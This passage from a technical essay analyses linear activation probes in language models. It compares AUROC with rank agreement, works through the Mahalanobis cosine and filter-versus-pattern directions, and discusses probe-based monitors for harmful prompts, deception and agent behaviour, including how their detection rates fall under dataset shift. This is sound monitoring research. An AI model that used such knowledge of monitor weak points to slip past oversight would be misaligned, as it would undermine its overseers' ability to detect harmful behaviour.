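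Adding the scores w₁·h and w₂·h gives (w₁ + w₂)·h, which is itself a linear probe, so a gain from combining them would show that the in-domain probe was not the best linear probe for the target dataset. The in-domain probe may have missed a cue that the source dataset made easier to find, or it may have been a noisy estimate from a few hundred examples, in which case averaging it with any other reasonable estimate would help.

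To separate these explanations, one could train a second in-domain probe on fresh examples from the target dataset, match its AUROC to the transferred probe's, and combine it with the first in the same way. If the transferred probe adds no more than this second probe does, training noise is enough to explain the gain. The weights for both combinations must be chosen on examples outside the test set, because choosing them on the test set would itself raise the AUROC.

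If combining the two probes does not raise AUROC, the reason is also ambiguous. When their AUROCs are equal, it means the two scores are nearly the same within each class. When their AUROCs differ, the weaker probe may be a noisier version of the stronger one. And if the in-domain probe is already the best possible linear probe, no other linear probe can improve it. In that special case, AUROC does determine how far the two probes agree.

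### When the order within a class matters

Two perfect probes with suitable thresholds are interchangeable for yes-or-no classification, no matter how differently they rank the positives. These differences matter when people act on only part of a ranking or treat the scores as measurements.

One such use is review with a limited budget. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) recommends probes as a first filter that takes little compute and passes suspicious conversations to a larger model. Suppose 500 of 10,000 conversations are harmful and the budget covers only the 100 with the highest scores. Two probes with an AUROC of 1 would each send 100 harmful conversations for review, but the two sets might not overlap at all. If the probes' orders within the harmful class were unrelated, the sets would share about 20 conversations. One probe might repeatedly pass on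 the same type of harm while the other caught a wider range. With a budget of 500, both would send the same conversations.

A second use of a ranking is to set a threshold that allows very few false alarms. The share of positives above the threshold does depend on positive–negative pairs, but mainly on those involving the few highest-scoring negatives, whereas AUROC averages over all the negatives. The order among the negatives also determines which harmless cases trigger the alarms. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) notes that when monitoring is costly, the share of positives caught at a 1% false-positive rate can matter more than AUROC.

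Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, compared directions for detecting harmful prompts in 12 small language models. The directions were computed from 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. Those trained to maximise a smooth version of AUROC had an average AUROC of 0.982, compared with 0.975 for the mean-difference directions. At a 1% false-positive rate, the trained directions detected 79.7% of harmful prompts and the mean-difference directions detected 70.6%.

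Much of that difference is normal, because a small change in AUROC near its ceiling implies a larger change in detection. For Gaussian scores with equal spread, AUROCs of 0.982 and 0.975 correspond to catching about 74% and 67% of harmful prompts at a 1% false-positive rate. But a transferred probe lost much more detection at that rate than its AUROC suggested. When Llorente-Saguer applied the mean-difference direction from the base version of Gemma-3 to the instruction-tuned version, AUROC was still 0.922, but the probe caught only 17.5% of harmful prompts, while the Gaussian model would predict about 37%. The instruction-tuned model's own direction caught 75.1%.

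*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) found a similar problem with monitors for language-model agents. One monitor reached an AUROC of 0.957, but it caught only 64% of positives at a threshold certified for a 5% false-positive rate, and 74% at one certified for 10%. The minimum, set before testing, was 80% at both rates.

AUROC stays the same if every score on a new dataset falls by the same amount, but a threshold kept from the old dataset then catches fewer positives. Tsatsos set thresholds that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in one test suite, XSTest. The same thresholds caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in another, OR-Bench, although the probes still separated toxic from harmless prompts there with AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.84.

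The order within a class matters most directly when researchers read a score as the degree to which a text has some property. Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, tested this reading with financial texts. They built ten-sentence paragraphs with between zero and ten sentences about environmental matters, and checked whether two scores rose with the number of environmental sentences. One score came from a linear probe, and the other was the activations' average similarity to five "concept vectors" that a non-linear classifier had found.

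The probe's score and the concept-vector score both had an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 on single sentences from Gemma-4-31B-it. On the paragraphs, the probe's score had a Spearman correlation of 0.80 with the number of environmental sentences, compared with 0.41 for the concept-vector score. Among paragraphs that mixed both kinds of sentence, the correlations were 0.71 and 0.15. A yes-or-no label for the presence of environmental content would not reveal this last difference, because it would put all the mixed paragraphs in the same class.

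The result doesn't show that linear probes always measure degree better. With another model, Qwen-3-14B, the concept-vector score did better on the same test, 0.83 against 0.74, even though the two methods' AUROCs on single sentences were again nearly equal. Part of the difference may also come from moving from sentences to paragraphs, which is itself a dataset shift. Hazenoot and colleagues add that the available datasets have only yes-or-no labels and that the scores have yet to be tested against human judgements of degree.

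The rhetorical-question datasets have the same limitation. When one probe ranks a long argument above a short retort and another does the reverse, the labels don't show which question is more rhetorical, because both have the same label. We would need human ratings of how rhetorical each question is to tell whether one order is better or both probes are mostly ranking by something else.

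## When AUROC does fix the agreement between two probes

Two probes' AUROCs determine the correlation between their scores if the in-domain probe is the best possible linear probe for the target dataset and scores are roughly Gaussian. Without such conditions, AUROC usually doesn't determine how far two probes agree. Ying and colleagues proved the result and found that the transferred probe's AUROC and the correlation were almost linearly related in experiments on 24 datasets. For a given target dataset, both depend only on how well the transferred probe separates the classes. If real in-domain probes were close to the best possible, a low correlation would add no information beyond the drop in AUROC.

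### The Mahalanobis cosine as a correlation between scores

The Mahalanobis cosine of two weight vectors u and v is

uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu · vᵀΣv),

where Σ is a covariance matrix of the activations. With the identity matrix in place of Σ, this is the plain cosine.

The Mahalanobis cosine is the Pearson correlation between the two probes' scores on the data used to compute Σ, because uᵀΣv is the covariance between the scores u·h and v·h, and uᵀΣu and vᵀΣv are their variances. This holds for any distribution of activations.

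The result is the correlation between the two probes' scores, either within a class if Σ is the within-class covariance, or over the whole dataset if Σ is the total covariance, which also includes the difference between the class means. Ying and colleagues use the total covariance.

The name can mislead, because the better-known Mahalanobis distance between two data points uses the inverse covariance. Here the vectors are weights that multiply the data, so the covariance itself appears. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) uses a similar weighting by the data to compare the matrices that attention heads use to read and write activations, because two matrices may look alike or different in subspaces that hold little of the data.

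### Why an optimal in-domain probe leaves no freedom

Suppose the in-domain probe has the Fisher direction w_F = Σ⁻¹Δμ, where Σ is now the within-class covariance. Multiplying both sides by Σ gives Σw_F = Δμ. For a transferred probe with weights w, the within-class covariance between the two probes' scores is then

wᵀΣw_F = w·Δμ,

which is also the distance between the class means of the transferred probe's scores. Dividing by the within-class standard deviations of the two scores gives

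within-class correlation = s/z,

where s is the transferred probe's separation on the target data and z is the in-domain probe's, the largest that any linear probe can reach.

In the two-coordinate example from the first section, the mean-difference direction had a separation of 1.26 and the Fisher direction had 2.11, so their scores should have a within-class correlation of 1.26/2.11 ≈ 0.60. Calculating the correlation directly from the weights (2, 2) and (2, 2/9) and the variances 1 and 9 gives the same number.

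The correlation must equal s/z, because otherwise the in-domain probe would not be optimal. If the correlation were lower, the transferred probe would contain information about the label that the in-domain probe lacked, and adding a little of the transferred score to the in-domain score would improve the separation. If it were higher, subtracting a little would improve it. The transferred score must therefore be a multiple of the in-domain score plus noise unrelated to the label.

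To get the correlation over the whole dataset, put r = s/z into the formula for total correlation in the previous section. The result is the closed form that Ying and colleagues proved:

total correlation = (s/z) · √((1 + κz²)/(1 + κs²)),

where κ = π(1 − π), or 1/4 for balanced classes. In the two-coordinate example with balanced classes, it is 0.74.

The argument so far uses only means and covariances. Converting the separation s to AUROC, through AUROC = Φ(s/√2), also requires the scores to be Gaussian within each class, which is a much weaker condition than Gaussian activations. The two classes can have different variances, as long as s is computed using their average.

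*Theory of Agreement-on-the-Line in Linear Models and Gaussian Data* (Baek, Raghunathan and Kolter, 2025) proves a related result about yes-or-no predictions. For balanced Gaussian classes, the share of examples on which two linear classifiers give the same answer depends on each classifier's accuracy and on their within-class Mahalanobis cosine. The accuracies alone therefore don't generally determine the agreement, but they do when one classifier is optimal, because the cosine must then equal s/z.

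### Why the relation is almost a straight line

When z is very large, the closed form for balanced classes approaches s/√(4 + s²). The table compares this limit with AUROC and with the curve's tangent at chance level.

| Separation of transferred probe | Correlation with in-domain scores | AUROC of transferred probe | AUROC on the straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
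| 1 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

As separation grows, AUROC and the correlation both rise steadily at first and then level off. They level off at similar rates, so the plot of AUROC against the correlation is nearly straight. Its slope is 1/√π, or about 0.56, at zero separation. The slope rises slightly to 0.63 at a separation of about 1.4, then falls toward zero as the correlation approaches 1.

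The same AUROC implies a higher correlation when z is smaller. A transferred probe with an AUROC of 0.75 has a correlation of 0.43 with a nearly perfect in-domain probe, but 0.64 with an optimal in-domain probe that has an AUROC of 0.90. The second correlation is higher because the nearly perfect probe's scores vary mostly with the label, while the weaker probe's scores also vary a good deal within each class, and the transferred probe shares some of that variation.

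### The comparison across 24 datasets

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) first reported the near-straight line, for truthfulness datasets and one model. The later paper by Ying and colleagues tested it on ten truthfulness datasets, six datasets about gender and eight standard language benchmarks covering tasks such as sentiment, topic and common-sense questions. The gender datasets include tweets and short biographies.

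For each pair of datasets within a group, they trained a logistic probe on the source and split the target data in half. They used one half to compute the covariance and train the in-domain probe, and the other to measure the transferred probe's AUROC. They then fitted one straight line to AUROC against the Mahalanobis cosine and another to AUROC against the plain cosine. The table gives each line's R², the share of the variation in AUROC that it accounts for.

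| Data and model | R² with Mahalanobis cosine | R² with plain cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama-3.3-70B, layer 33 | 0.98 | 0.44 |
| Truthfulness, Llama-3.3-70B, layers 20, 50 and 65 | 0.96 to 0.99 | 0.42 to 0.63 |
| Gender, Llama-3.3-70B, layer 33 | 0.98 | 0.72 |
| Language benchmarks, Llama-3.3-70B, layer 33 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Truthfulness, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.94 | 0.53 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.99 | 0.66 |

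The Mahalanobis cosine predicted better than the plain cosine in every condition. The gap was by far the largest on the language benchmarks, where the plain cosine predicted almost nothing. Both measures were tested on the same wide range of AUROCs, including many pairs with poor transfer, so although a wide range makes a high R² easier to reach, it doesn't by itself explain the gap.

The correlations between coordinates also matter. When Ying and colleagues set all the covariances to zero but kept the variances, R² fell from 0.98 to 0.44 for truthfulness at layer 33, and from 0.94 to 0.002 for the language benchmarks. Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, a standard method for stabilising covariance estimates, barely changed the results.

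These experiments give good reason to prefer the Mahalanobis cosine for predicting transfer. They don't include rank agreement or tail overlap on test examples, the measures that diverged for rhetorical questions.

### Where the relation breaks down

The proof depends on the in-domain probe having the Fisher direction, or one close to it. When Ying and colleagues used mean-difference probes on the truthfulness data instead, R² fell from 0.98 to 0.79. This limits what we can conclude from the theorem about the passages Yao and colleagues compared, since they ranked them using mean-difference directions.

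Using the within-class covariance instead of the total covariance lowered R² to 0.83. The Mahalanobis cosine is then exactly s/z, which keeps rising in proportion to the separation while AUROC levels off, so the plot of one against the other is curved.

When z is small, each target dataset still gives a nearly straight line, but the slopes differ between datasets. At chance level, the slope is 0.25 for z = 1, 0.40 for z = 2 and 0.47 for z = 3. In simulated data with z between 0.1 and 2, a single line through all the points had an R² of only 0.67.

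Unequal class sizes also change the slope, because κ falls as one class becomes rarer. In simulations where the share of positives ranged from 50% down to 0.4%, a single fitted line had an R² of 0.84. The closed form still holds with the correct κ, so anyone who knows the class proportions can correct for them.

Whether the scores are Gaussian seems to matter less. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* describes simulations with five distributions, including some very heavy-tailed ones and a skewed one. In all five, R² was at least 0.957 for the Mahalanobis cosine and at most 0.553 for the plain cosine.

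### Did the in-domain probes memorise the labels?

A single line fits all the datasets well partly because the estimates of z are large. They range from 22 to 2,725, and any value above 20 brings a dataset's slope within 0.5% of the limiting slope. For comparison, an AUROC of 0.95, which every in-domain probe exceeded, requires a separation of 2.3, and an AUROC of 0.999 requires 4.4.

Ying and colleagues estimated z on the same half of the data they used to train the in-domain probes. Each half had about 185 to 2,000 examples, while the activations of Llama-3.3-70B have 8,192 dimensions. Carmichael and Marron (2017) explain in *Geometric Insights into Support Vector Machine Behavior using the KKT Conditions* that when the number of dimensions is at least the number of examples minus one, as it is here, some directions give every training example of a class the same score. The within-class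 standard deviation along these directions is zero, so the separation on the training data has no finite maximum.

An estimate of z can then be finite only if the inversion of the covariance is regularized. Ying and colleagues added 10⁻⁶ to each diagonal entry of the covariance when computing their Fisher directions. If they did the same when estimating z, the size of z would depend largely on that constant, and dividing the constant by 100 would make z about ten times larger.

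The estimates also rise with depth in Llama-3.3-70B, from an average of 123 at layer 20 to 285 at layer 33, 534 at layer 50 and 852 at layer 65. Multiplying all the activations by the same number changes an estimate limited by a fixed constant, but not the true separation. Activations usually get larger in later layers, so overfitting would produce this pattern, though better separation in later layers could also contribute.

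A probe can still memorise its training labels even if the activations vary mainly along a few directions. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* puts the effective number of dimensions below 200, but the Fisher direction divides by the variance, so it can give very large weights to the thousands of directions where activations barely vary.

Even with fewer dimensions than examples, the bias can be large. Hjort (1986), in *Notes on the Theory of Statistical Symbol Recognition*, derived an approximation for it. For balanced classes with n examples in all and p dimensions, it is close to

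expected squared separation on training data ≈ (z² + 4p/n)/(1 − p/n).

The numerator includes the error in estimating the class means, and the denominator reflects the error in estimating the covariance. With 1,000 examples and a true maximum separation of 3, the training estimate would be about 3.2 in 100 dimensions and about 11 in 900. The formula breaks down as p approaches n, and in most of these experiments p was larger than n.

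A probe that memorises its labels gives nearly the same score to every training example in a class, so its scores on those examples are essentially the labels on a different scale. When the classes are balanced, the limiting formula s/√(4 + s²) equals the correlation between the transferred probe's scores and the labels. The main experiments may therefore show mostly that a probe's correlation with the labels in one half of the data predicts its AUROC in the other half. This result is sound, but it does not show that two probes agree on new examples.

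This concern also applies to the logistic probes. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* used very weak regularisation, which brings logistic regression close to a support vector machine when the training classes are separable. Carmichael and Marron showed that, when there are many dimensions and few examples, a support vector machine behaves like a modified version of the direction onto which each training class projects to a single point. Consistent with this, Mahalanobis cosines computed with the logistic directions correlated above 0.99 with those computed with the Fisher directions in every condition.

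The overfitted probes are still useful, with in-domain AUROCs all above 0.95, even though *Optimal Test-Data Piling in HDLSS Classification with Covariance Heterogeneity* (2022) notes that the direction with the widest gap between collapsed classes tends to generalise poorly. Overfitting also doesn't affect the theorem, which holds for any means and covariance, but it is unclear whether the closed form, with its very large z, describes agreement on unseen examples. One could test this by correlating the two probes' scores on the half of the target data that neither probe has seen. If the true values of z lie between 2.3 and 4.4, the slopes at chance level should range from about 0.43 to 0.51 instead of all being close to 0.56.

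### How much disagreement to expect on rhetorical questions

The rhetorical-question experiment measured agreement on test examples, so its results can be compared with the closed form. The table shows the Spearman correlation expected if the in-domain probe is optimal, the classes are balanced and the scores are Gaussian within each class. These figures and the others below are original calculations, not results from Yao and colleagues.

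| AUROC of transferred probe | In-domain AUROC 0.80 | In-domain AUROC 0.85 | In-domain AUROC 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.76 |

AUROC understates the loss under transfer. A drop from 0.90 to 0.75 cuts the separation between the classes almost in half. The transferred score is then largely noise, so many examples must change rank.

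The table covers the ranges of AUROC observed for the trained probes. In deeper layers, these probes' rankings often had a Spearman correlation of 0.5 or lower. If the correlation is 0.5, a drop in AUROC from 0.85 to 0.75 accounts for a little more than half of the shortfall from perfect agreement, a drop from 0.90 to 0.75 for about three quarters, and a drop from 0.90 to 0.70 for nearly all. Yao and colleagues report ranges of AUROC across models and layers, so more precise shares would require matching each correlation to the AUROCs from the same layer.

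The remaining disagreement between the probes doesn't have to come from dataset shift. On Reddit, the mean-difference and trained probes came from the same training questions and had AUROCs of about 0.80 and 0.80 to 0.85. If the trained probe were optimal, their Spearman correlation would be at least 0.86, but it was about 0.6, so the formula overestimates agreement by at least 0.26 even without shift. Under transfer to Reddit, with AUROCs of 0.85 and 0.75, it overestimates agreement by about 0.22.

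A likely reason is that the Reddit probes were far from optimal, since each had only 384 training questions to set 64 weights. For an unregularised Fisher probe trained on n balanced examples, a standard approximation for the separation on new examples is

d ≈ z²√(1 − p/n) / √(z² + 4p/n).

With 384 examples and 64 dimensions, a probe with an AUROC of 0.85 on new examples would have about 0.93 on its training examples, and the best possible probe would have about 0.89. These numbers are only a rough guide because the actual probes used logistic or hinge loss and were chosen by validation performance.

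If the in-domain probe isn't optimal, its score also consists of the optimal score plus noise. Within each class, the in-domain probe's score then has a correlation of d/z with the optimal score, and the transferred probe's score has a correlation of s/z. If the noise in the two scores is unrelated, the correlation between the probes is the product, sd/z². For Reddit, where the transferred AUROC is 0.75, accounting for noise in both scores lowers the expected within-class correlation from 0.65 to 0.45 and the expected Spearman correlation from 0.72 to 0.57. An observed value of 0.5 is then close to what we would expect.

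The assumption of unrelated noise holds only on average. Baek and colleagues modelled trained classifiers as mixtures of the optimal one and random vectors. They found that the similarity between pairs of these classifiers varied widely when the variance was concentrated in a few dimensions, as it is in language models. A single pair of datasets could therefore show noticeably more or less agreement than the formula predicts.

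Noise in the target's training data explains much less on Twitter, where the in-domain probes had 3,200 training examples. With AUROCs of 0.90 and 0.75, the same correction lowers the expected Spearman correlation only from 0.63 to 0.62. If the observed correlation was 0.5, a gap of about 0.12 remains. Compressing the two datasets separately could contribute to this gap, because the Twitter probe can be optimal only within the 64 Twitter components. A Reddit probe applied to Twitter also uses directions outside those components. If those directions contain further information about the label, the within-class correlation need not equal s/z.

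The calculation fits the top of the ranking less well. In the previous section, two probes on Reddit with AUROCs of 0.75 and a within-class correlation of 0.4 had expected overlaps of 0.27 for the top fifth and 0.29 for the bottom fifth. Here the in-domain probe has a higher AUROC, and the expected within-class correlation is slightly higher even after allowing for training noise, so both overlaps should be higher. The observed overlap at the bottom, 0.3 to 0.4, agrees with this, but the overlap at the top was often below 0.2. A drop in AUROC and a small training set can therefore explain most of the disagreement over the whole Reddit ranking, but not why the probes agree so little about which questions are the most rhetorical.

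## Why probe directions differ even when the concept's axis is the same

Two probes can have a low plain cosine even if the concept moves activations along the same axis in both datasets. Other properties of the texts may be correlated differently in the two datasets, the probes' weights may differ in dimensions where the activations barely vary, or the training set may be too small to estimate the direction precisely. A low cosine is evidence about the concept only if the difference between the classes' average activations has also changed direction, and even then something other than the concept may have caused the change.

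*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) compares five probe directions each for deception, high-stakes situations and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). It explains that cosines well below 1 "mean genuinely different directions". The directions do differ geometrically, but for each behaviour they come from five methods applied at the same layer, so the angles between them can't reflect five different concepts.

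### When the noise changes

Suppose activations have two coordinates. In both dataset A and dataset B, the positive class averages 2 higher than the negative class on the first coordinate and the same on the second, so the mean difference is (2, 0). Each coordinate has a variance of 1 within each class. The datasets differ only in the correlation between the two coordinates within a class, which is +0.8 in A and −0.8 in B.

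The correlation between the two coordinates could change sign even if the model encodes the concept and other properties the same way in both datasets. Suppose the first coordinate rises with both rhetorical intent and anger, and the second rises with formality. If angry writers tend to be formal in A and informal in B, the correlation can be positive in A and negative in B.

The Fisher direction, Σ⁻¹Δμ, is proportional to (1, −0.8) in A and (1, 0.8) in B. In A, the second coordinate tends to be high when noise has pushed the first one up, so subtracting some of the second coordinate cancels part of the noise in the first. In B, adding it does the same. The cosine between the two directions is (1 − 0.64)/(1 + 0.64), or 0.22, an angle of 77 degrees.

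| Probe direction | AUROC on A | AUROC on B |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher direction from A, (1, −0.8) | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Fisher direction from B, (1, 0.8) | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Mean-difference direction, (1, 0) | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The probe from A keeps the class means 2 apart on both datasets. But the standard deviation of its scores within a class rises from 0.6 on A to 1.71 on B, because on B the probe adds to the noise it should cancel. Its separation therefore falls from 3.33 to 1.17. The mean-difference direction does worse than the Fisher direction on the data used to fit them but better after transfer, which is why Marks and Tegmark recommended it for new distributions.

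On B, with balanced classes, the two Fisher probes' scores have a correlation of 0.59, although the plain cosine between their directions is 0.22. The scores are much more alike than the cosine suggests because the coordinate that carries the concept contributes most to both.

### Weights on dimensions that barely vary

Because plain cosine ignores how much the data vary along each dimension, it can make two nearly identical probes look like opposites.

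Suppose two uncorrelated coordinates have standard deviations of 1 and 0.01, and two probes have weights (1, 10) and (1, −10). The probes point in almost opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.98. But the second coordinate contributes a standard deviation of only 0.1 to each probe's scores, compared with 1 from the first, so the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.98 and rank the examples almost identically.

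Standardising activations before training can produce large weights on such dimensions. Researchers often divide each coordinate by its standard deviation, train the probe, and then divide each weight by the same number so that the probe works on the original activations. The two probes above have weights (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) in standardised coordinates, where their cosine is 0.98. In the original coordinates, their cosine is −0.98.

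Real activations have many such dimensions. Ying and colleagues argue that thousands of them in their truthfulness data add noise to the plain cosine and can hide real alignment between probes, a problem the Mahalanobis cosine avoids.

A dimension with little variance can still be useful. If its standard deviation within each class is 0.01 and the class means differ by 0.03, the means are three standard deviations apart, and a probe that gives the dimension a large weight is using a real signal. The plain cosine can't distinguish this case from one in which the weight barely affects the probe's scores.

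### Too few examples to settle the direction

When activations have more dimensions than there are training examples, many weight vectors give the same training scores. With 500 examples in 4,096 dimensions, at least 3,596 independent directions are perpendicular to every training activation, so adding any of them to the weights leaves the training scores unchanged. New examples may vary along these directions, though, so the choice of weight vector can affect both the rankings on test data and the cosine similarity between probes.

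The training method determines whether a probe's weights have a component along directions that don't affect the training scores. A penalty on the sum of squared weights removes this component. Plain gradient descent has the same effect if the weights start at zero, because each update is a weighted sum of training activations. If the weights start at random values, their initial component along those directions stays in the final probe.

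Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues point out that the optimiser matters even though the logistic loss is convex, so training can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. Without a penalty, the loss has no minimum when the training classes are perfectly separable, and different optimisers can move the weights in different directions. Plain gradient descent approaches the widest margin, but they found that Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, produced weights with a noticeably different distribution.

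Sampling variation alone can produce low cosines between probe directions. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025), ten probes trained on different 500-example subsets of the same data had an average pairwise cosine of only 0.25, even though the concept and noise distribution were the same for all ten. This is within the range that Yao and colleagues found between Twitter and Reddit directions. The comparison is loose because Yao and colleagues' probes had only 64 free weights and were probably less underdetermined.

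We can use such repeated probes to estimate what cosine to expect across datasets. We model each probe direction as a shared component plus an error unrelated to the other probes' errors. If the average cosine between probes is 0.25, each has a cosine of √0.25, or 0.5, with the shared direction. The average of ten probes would have a cosine of about 0.88 with the shared direction, because the errors partly cancel.

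The same reasoning gives a ceiling on the expected cosine between probes trained on different datasets. Let r₁ be the cosine between two probes trained on separate halves of the source dataset, and let r₂ be the equivalent for the target dataset. If the underlying direction is the same in both datasets, a source probe and a target probe should have a cosine of about √(r₁r₂). With r₁ = 0.5 and r₂ = 0.3, that is 0.39. An observed cosine of 0.35, or an angle of about 70 degrees, would then be only weak evidence that the underlying directions differ.

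### Filters and patterns

Neuroscientists had the same problem when they trained linear classifiers on brain recordings and interpreted the weights as maps of where a mental process takes place. They were confusing two vectors, which Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) distinguished in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. A filter is a set of weights that extracts a signal from the data. A pattern describes how strongly, and with what sign, the signal appears in each measurement channel. A linear probe's weight vector is a filter, and the direction along which activations move when the concept changes is a pattern.

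In one of their examples, the class means are (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so only the first channel differs between the classes. The second channel's correlation with the label is 0.04, which is sampling noise. The best linear classifier has weights proportional to (1, 2), so it gives the uninformative channel twice the weight of the informative one. Weighting the second channel cancels noise that the channels share, which raises the classifier output's correlation with the label to 0.92, compared with 0.83 for the first channel alone.

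Haufe and colleagues conclude that whether to use the filter or the pattern depends on the purpose. Someone building a brain-computer interface needs an accurate filter, but a surgeon deciding where to cut needs the pattern, because a large filter weight may belong to tissue unrelated to the function in question.

They also give a formula for turning one into the other. For a single probe with weights w, the pattern is proportional to

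a = Σₜw,

where Σₜ is the total covariance of the activations. Each entry of a is the covariance between one coordinate and the probe's score. In the two-dataset example above, with balanced classes, the filters (1, −0.8) and (1, 0.8) both give the pattern (1.36, 0). The filters are 77 degrees apart, but the patterns coincide and lie along the concept's axis.

Mehrafarin and Konstas (*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, 2026) measured how far apart filters and patterns are in language models. They had Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B solve problems from 25 tasks step by step, and saved the activation at each token of the reasoning. They then inserted each activation into a run in which the model had to answer the same question immediately, and labelled it "recovering" if the model answered correctly and "failed" if it didn't. For each task, layer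 and model, they trained a logistic probe to separate the two classes, which gave 150 probes across three layers per model. The average AUROC at the main layer was 0.84 for Llama and 0.80 for Qwen.

| Comparison | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Weights with the probe's own pattern | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Pattern with the mean difference | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Weights, least similar pair of training runs | 0.82 | 0.84 |
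| Patterns, least similar pair of training runs | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The figures are median plain cosines. For the last two rows, Mehrafarin and Konstas trained each probe five times, leaving out a different fifth of the questions each time, and compared the two versions that agreed least. The mean differences were as stable as the patterns.

A typical probe's weights were therefore more than 70 degrees from the direction along which the classes differed. Part of this angle may come from low-variance dimensions, because Mehrafarin and Konstas standardised the activations for training and converted the weights back before comparing them.

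The near-perfect match between patterns and mean differences follows largely from how logistic regression works. Without a penalty, training ends when each coordinate has the same covariance with the predicted probabilities as with the labels, and its covariance with the labels is proportional to the mean difference along that coordinate. Haufe and colleagues note that the match is exact for least-squares regression. The 0.99 result therefore isn't separate evidence about the model, but it does mean researchers can compute the mean difference directly instead of converting a probe's weights.

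The stability figures are more informative, and the real gap between weights and patterns is probably wider than it looks, because any two versions of a probe shared three quarters of their training questions and therefore much of their error. If each question contributes independent error, a rough calculation suggests that probes trained on entirely separate questions would have weight cosines of only about 0.3 to 0.4 and pattern cosines of about 0.96. The estimate for weights is not far from the average cosine of 0.25 among the toxicity probes.

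The effective number of examples per task was much smaller than the number of activations, which makes this instability less surprising. Each model supplied around two million activations per layer, but 20 of the 25 tasks had only 250 questions, and activations from the same chain of reasoning are strongly correlated.

### The argument for using patterns

Researchers have to choose one of these directions when they test whether a model depends on a concept or remove the concept from the model's activations. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, argue for the pattern. They use a simple model in which changing the concept by δ moves the activation by δv, where v is the pattern. A linear output with weights u then changes by δ(u·v), so it is independent of the concept exactly when u is perpendicular to the pattern. Making u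 perpendicular to the filter does not guarantee this independence, because u·v can still be large.

The argument also applies to concept erasure. In dataset A, a new linear probe would still reach an AUROC of 0.75 after the component of each activation along the filter (1, −0.8) is removed. Removing the component along the pattern (1, 0) instead leaves only the second coordinate, on which the classes have the same mean, and no linear probe would do better than chance.

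This affects how we interpret experiments that test a probe by deleting its direction. Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, studied a network with 27 million parameters that solves puzzles by repeatedly updating two internal states. Linear probes predicted with about 88% accuracy whether a Sudoku cell broke a row, column or box rule. Removing the probe directions affected the network's solutions about as little as removing random directions, so Rodrigues and Kang conclude that the probe directions have no special causal role. That may be true of the directions, but the removed weights are filters, and removing them may have left much of the information about rule violations in the network. Deleting the pattern as well would be a fairer test of whether the network uses this information.

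Fel and colleagues tested their argument on Waterbirds, a set of images in which researchers paste birds onto photographs of land or water. In their version of the training data, every landbird appears on land and every waterbird on water, so a classifier can succeed by looking only at the background. They trained classifiers on fixed activations from an image model and penalised dependence on the background along a chosen direction v. To vary that direction smoothly, they maximised

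R²(v) · V(v)^γ,

where R² is the squared correlation between the score along v and the background label, and V is the variance of the activations along v. Setting γ to 0 gives the Fisher direction and setting it to 1 gives the mean difference. Very large values give the direction along which the activations vary most, whatever the label.

On the worst of the four combinations of bird and background, the Fisher direction gave an accuracy of about 61% with a linear classifier and 63% with a nonlinear one, both lower than with an ordinary logistic probe's direction. Accuracy rose quickly as γ increased, levelled off for γ between 1 and 2, and then declined. The mean difference gave an accuracy above 94% with both classifiers in the paper's main comparison on fixed activations.

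The Fisher direction may perform poorly for two reasons. Fel and colleagues explain that it puts weight on coordinates with little variance, so a classifier penalized along it can still use the background through other directions. But they estimated the penalized directions from a validation set of only 512 images, and the activations have 384 dimensions. An inverse covariance estimated from so few images is noisy, so some of the improvement at higher γ could come from a more stable estimate. Either explanation favours the mean difference in practice.

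Patterns are better for comparing what two datasets have in common, but a monitor deployed on familiar data should use the more accurate probe. In the two-dataset example, that was the Fisher direction, which reached an AUROC of 0.99, while the mean-difference direction reached only 0.92.

### When the mean difference changes

The remaining possibility is that the difference between the classes' average activations has itself changed direction. Comparing this difference across datasets helps to isolate that cause, because the other causes largely don't affect it. The difference doesn't depend on how coordinates vary together within a class, and computing it involves no optimiser or penalty. Coordinates with little variance can't dominate it either, since with balanced classes the gap between the means on any coordinate is at most twice that coordinate's overall standard deviation.

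Sampling error remains, and the split-half method described above can correct for it. Suppose the mean differences from two halves of one dataset have a cosine of 0.8, and those from two halves of the other dataset have a cosine of 0.5. Even if the underlying mean differences were identical, the expected cosine between a half of one dataset and a half of the other would be only √(0.8 × 0.5), or about 0.63. If the observed cosine is 0.6, dividing by this ceiling gives 0.95, so the underlying mean differences are almost parallel. If it is 0.3, the corrected value is 0.47, which points to a real change.

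A second test measures how much of the loss in AUROC comes from each source. Take the mean difference from the source dataset and the within-class covariance from the target dataset, and combine them into the probe

w = Σ_B⁻¹Δμ_A.

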